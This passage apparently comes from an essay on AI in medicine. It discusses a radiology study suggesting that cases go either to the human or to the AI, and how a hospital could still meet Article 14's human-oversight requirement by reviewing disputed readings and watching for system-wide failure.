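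Agarwal and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from their study of radiologists: unless people learn to combine an AI's prediction with their own judgement properly, it is usually better to give each case to either the human or the AI than to have the human decide with the AI's help. A hospital that did this would need to know in advance whether the radiologist or the AI is better at reading each kind of scan. Under Article 14, it would still have to let somebody reverse the AI's readings, but that person wouldn't have to look at every one. She could instead review the cases that patients or their doctors dispute, and watch for signs that the system as a whole has started to fail.
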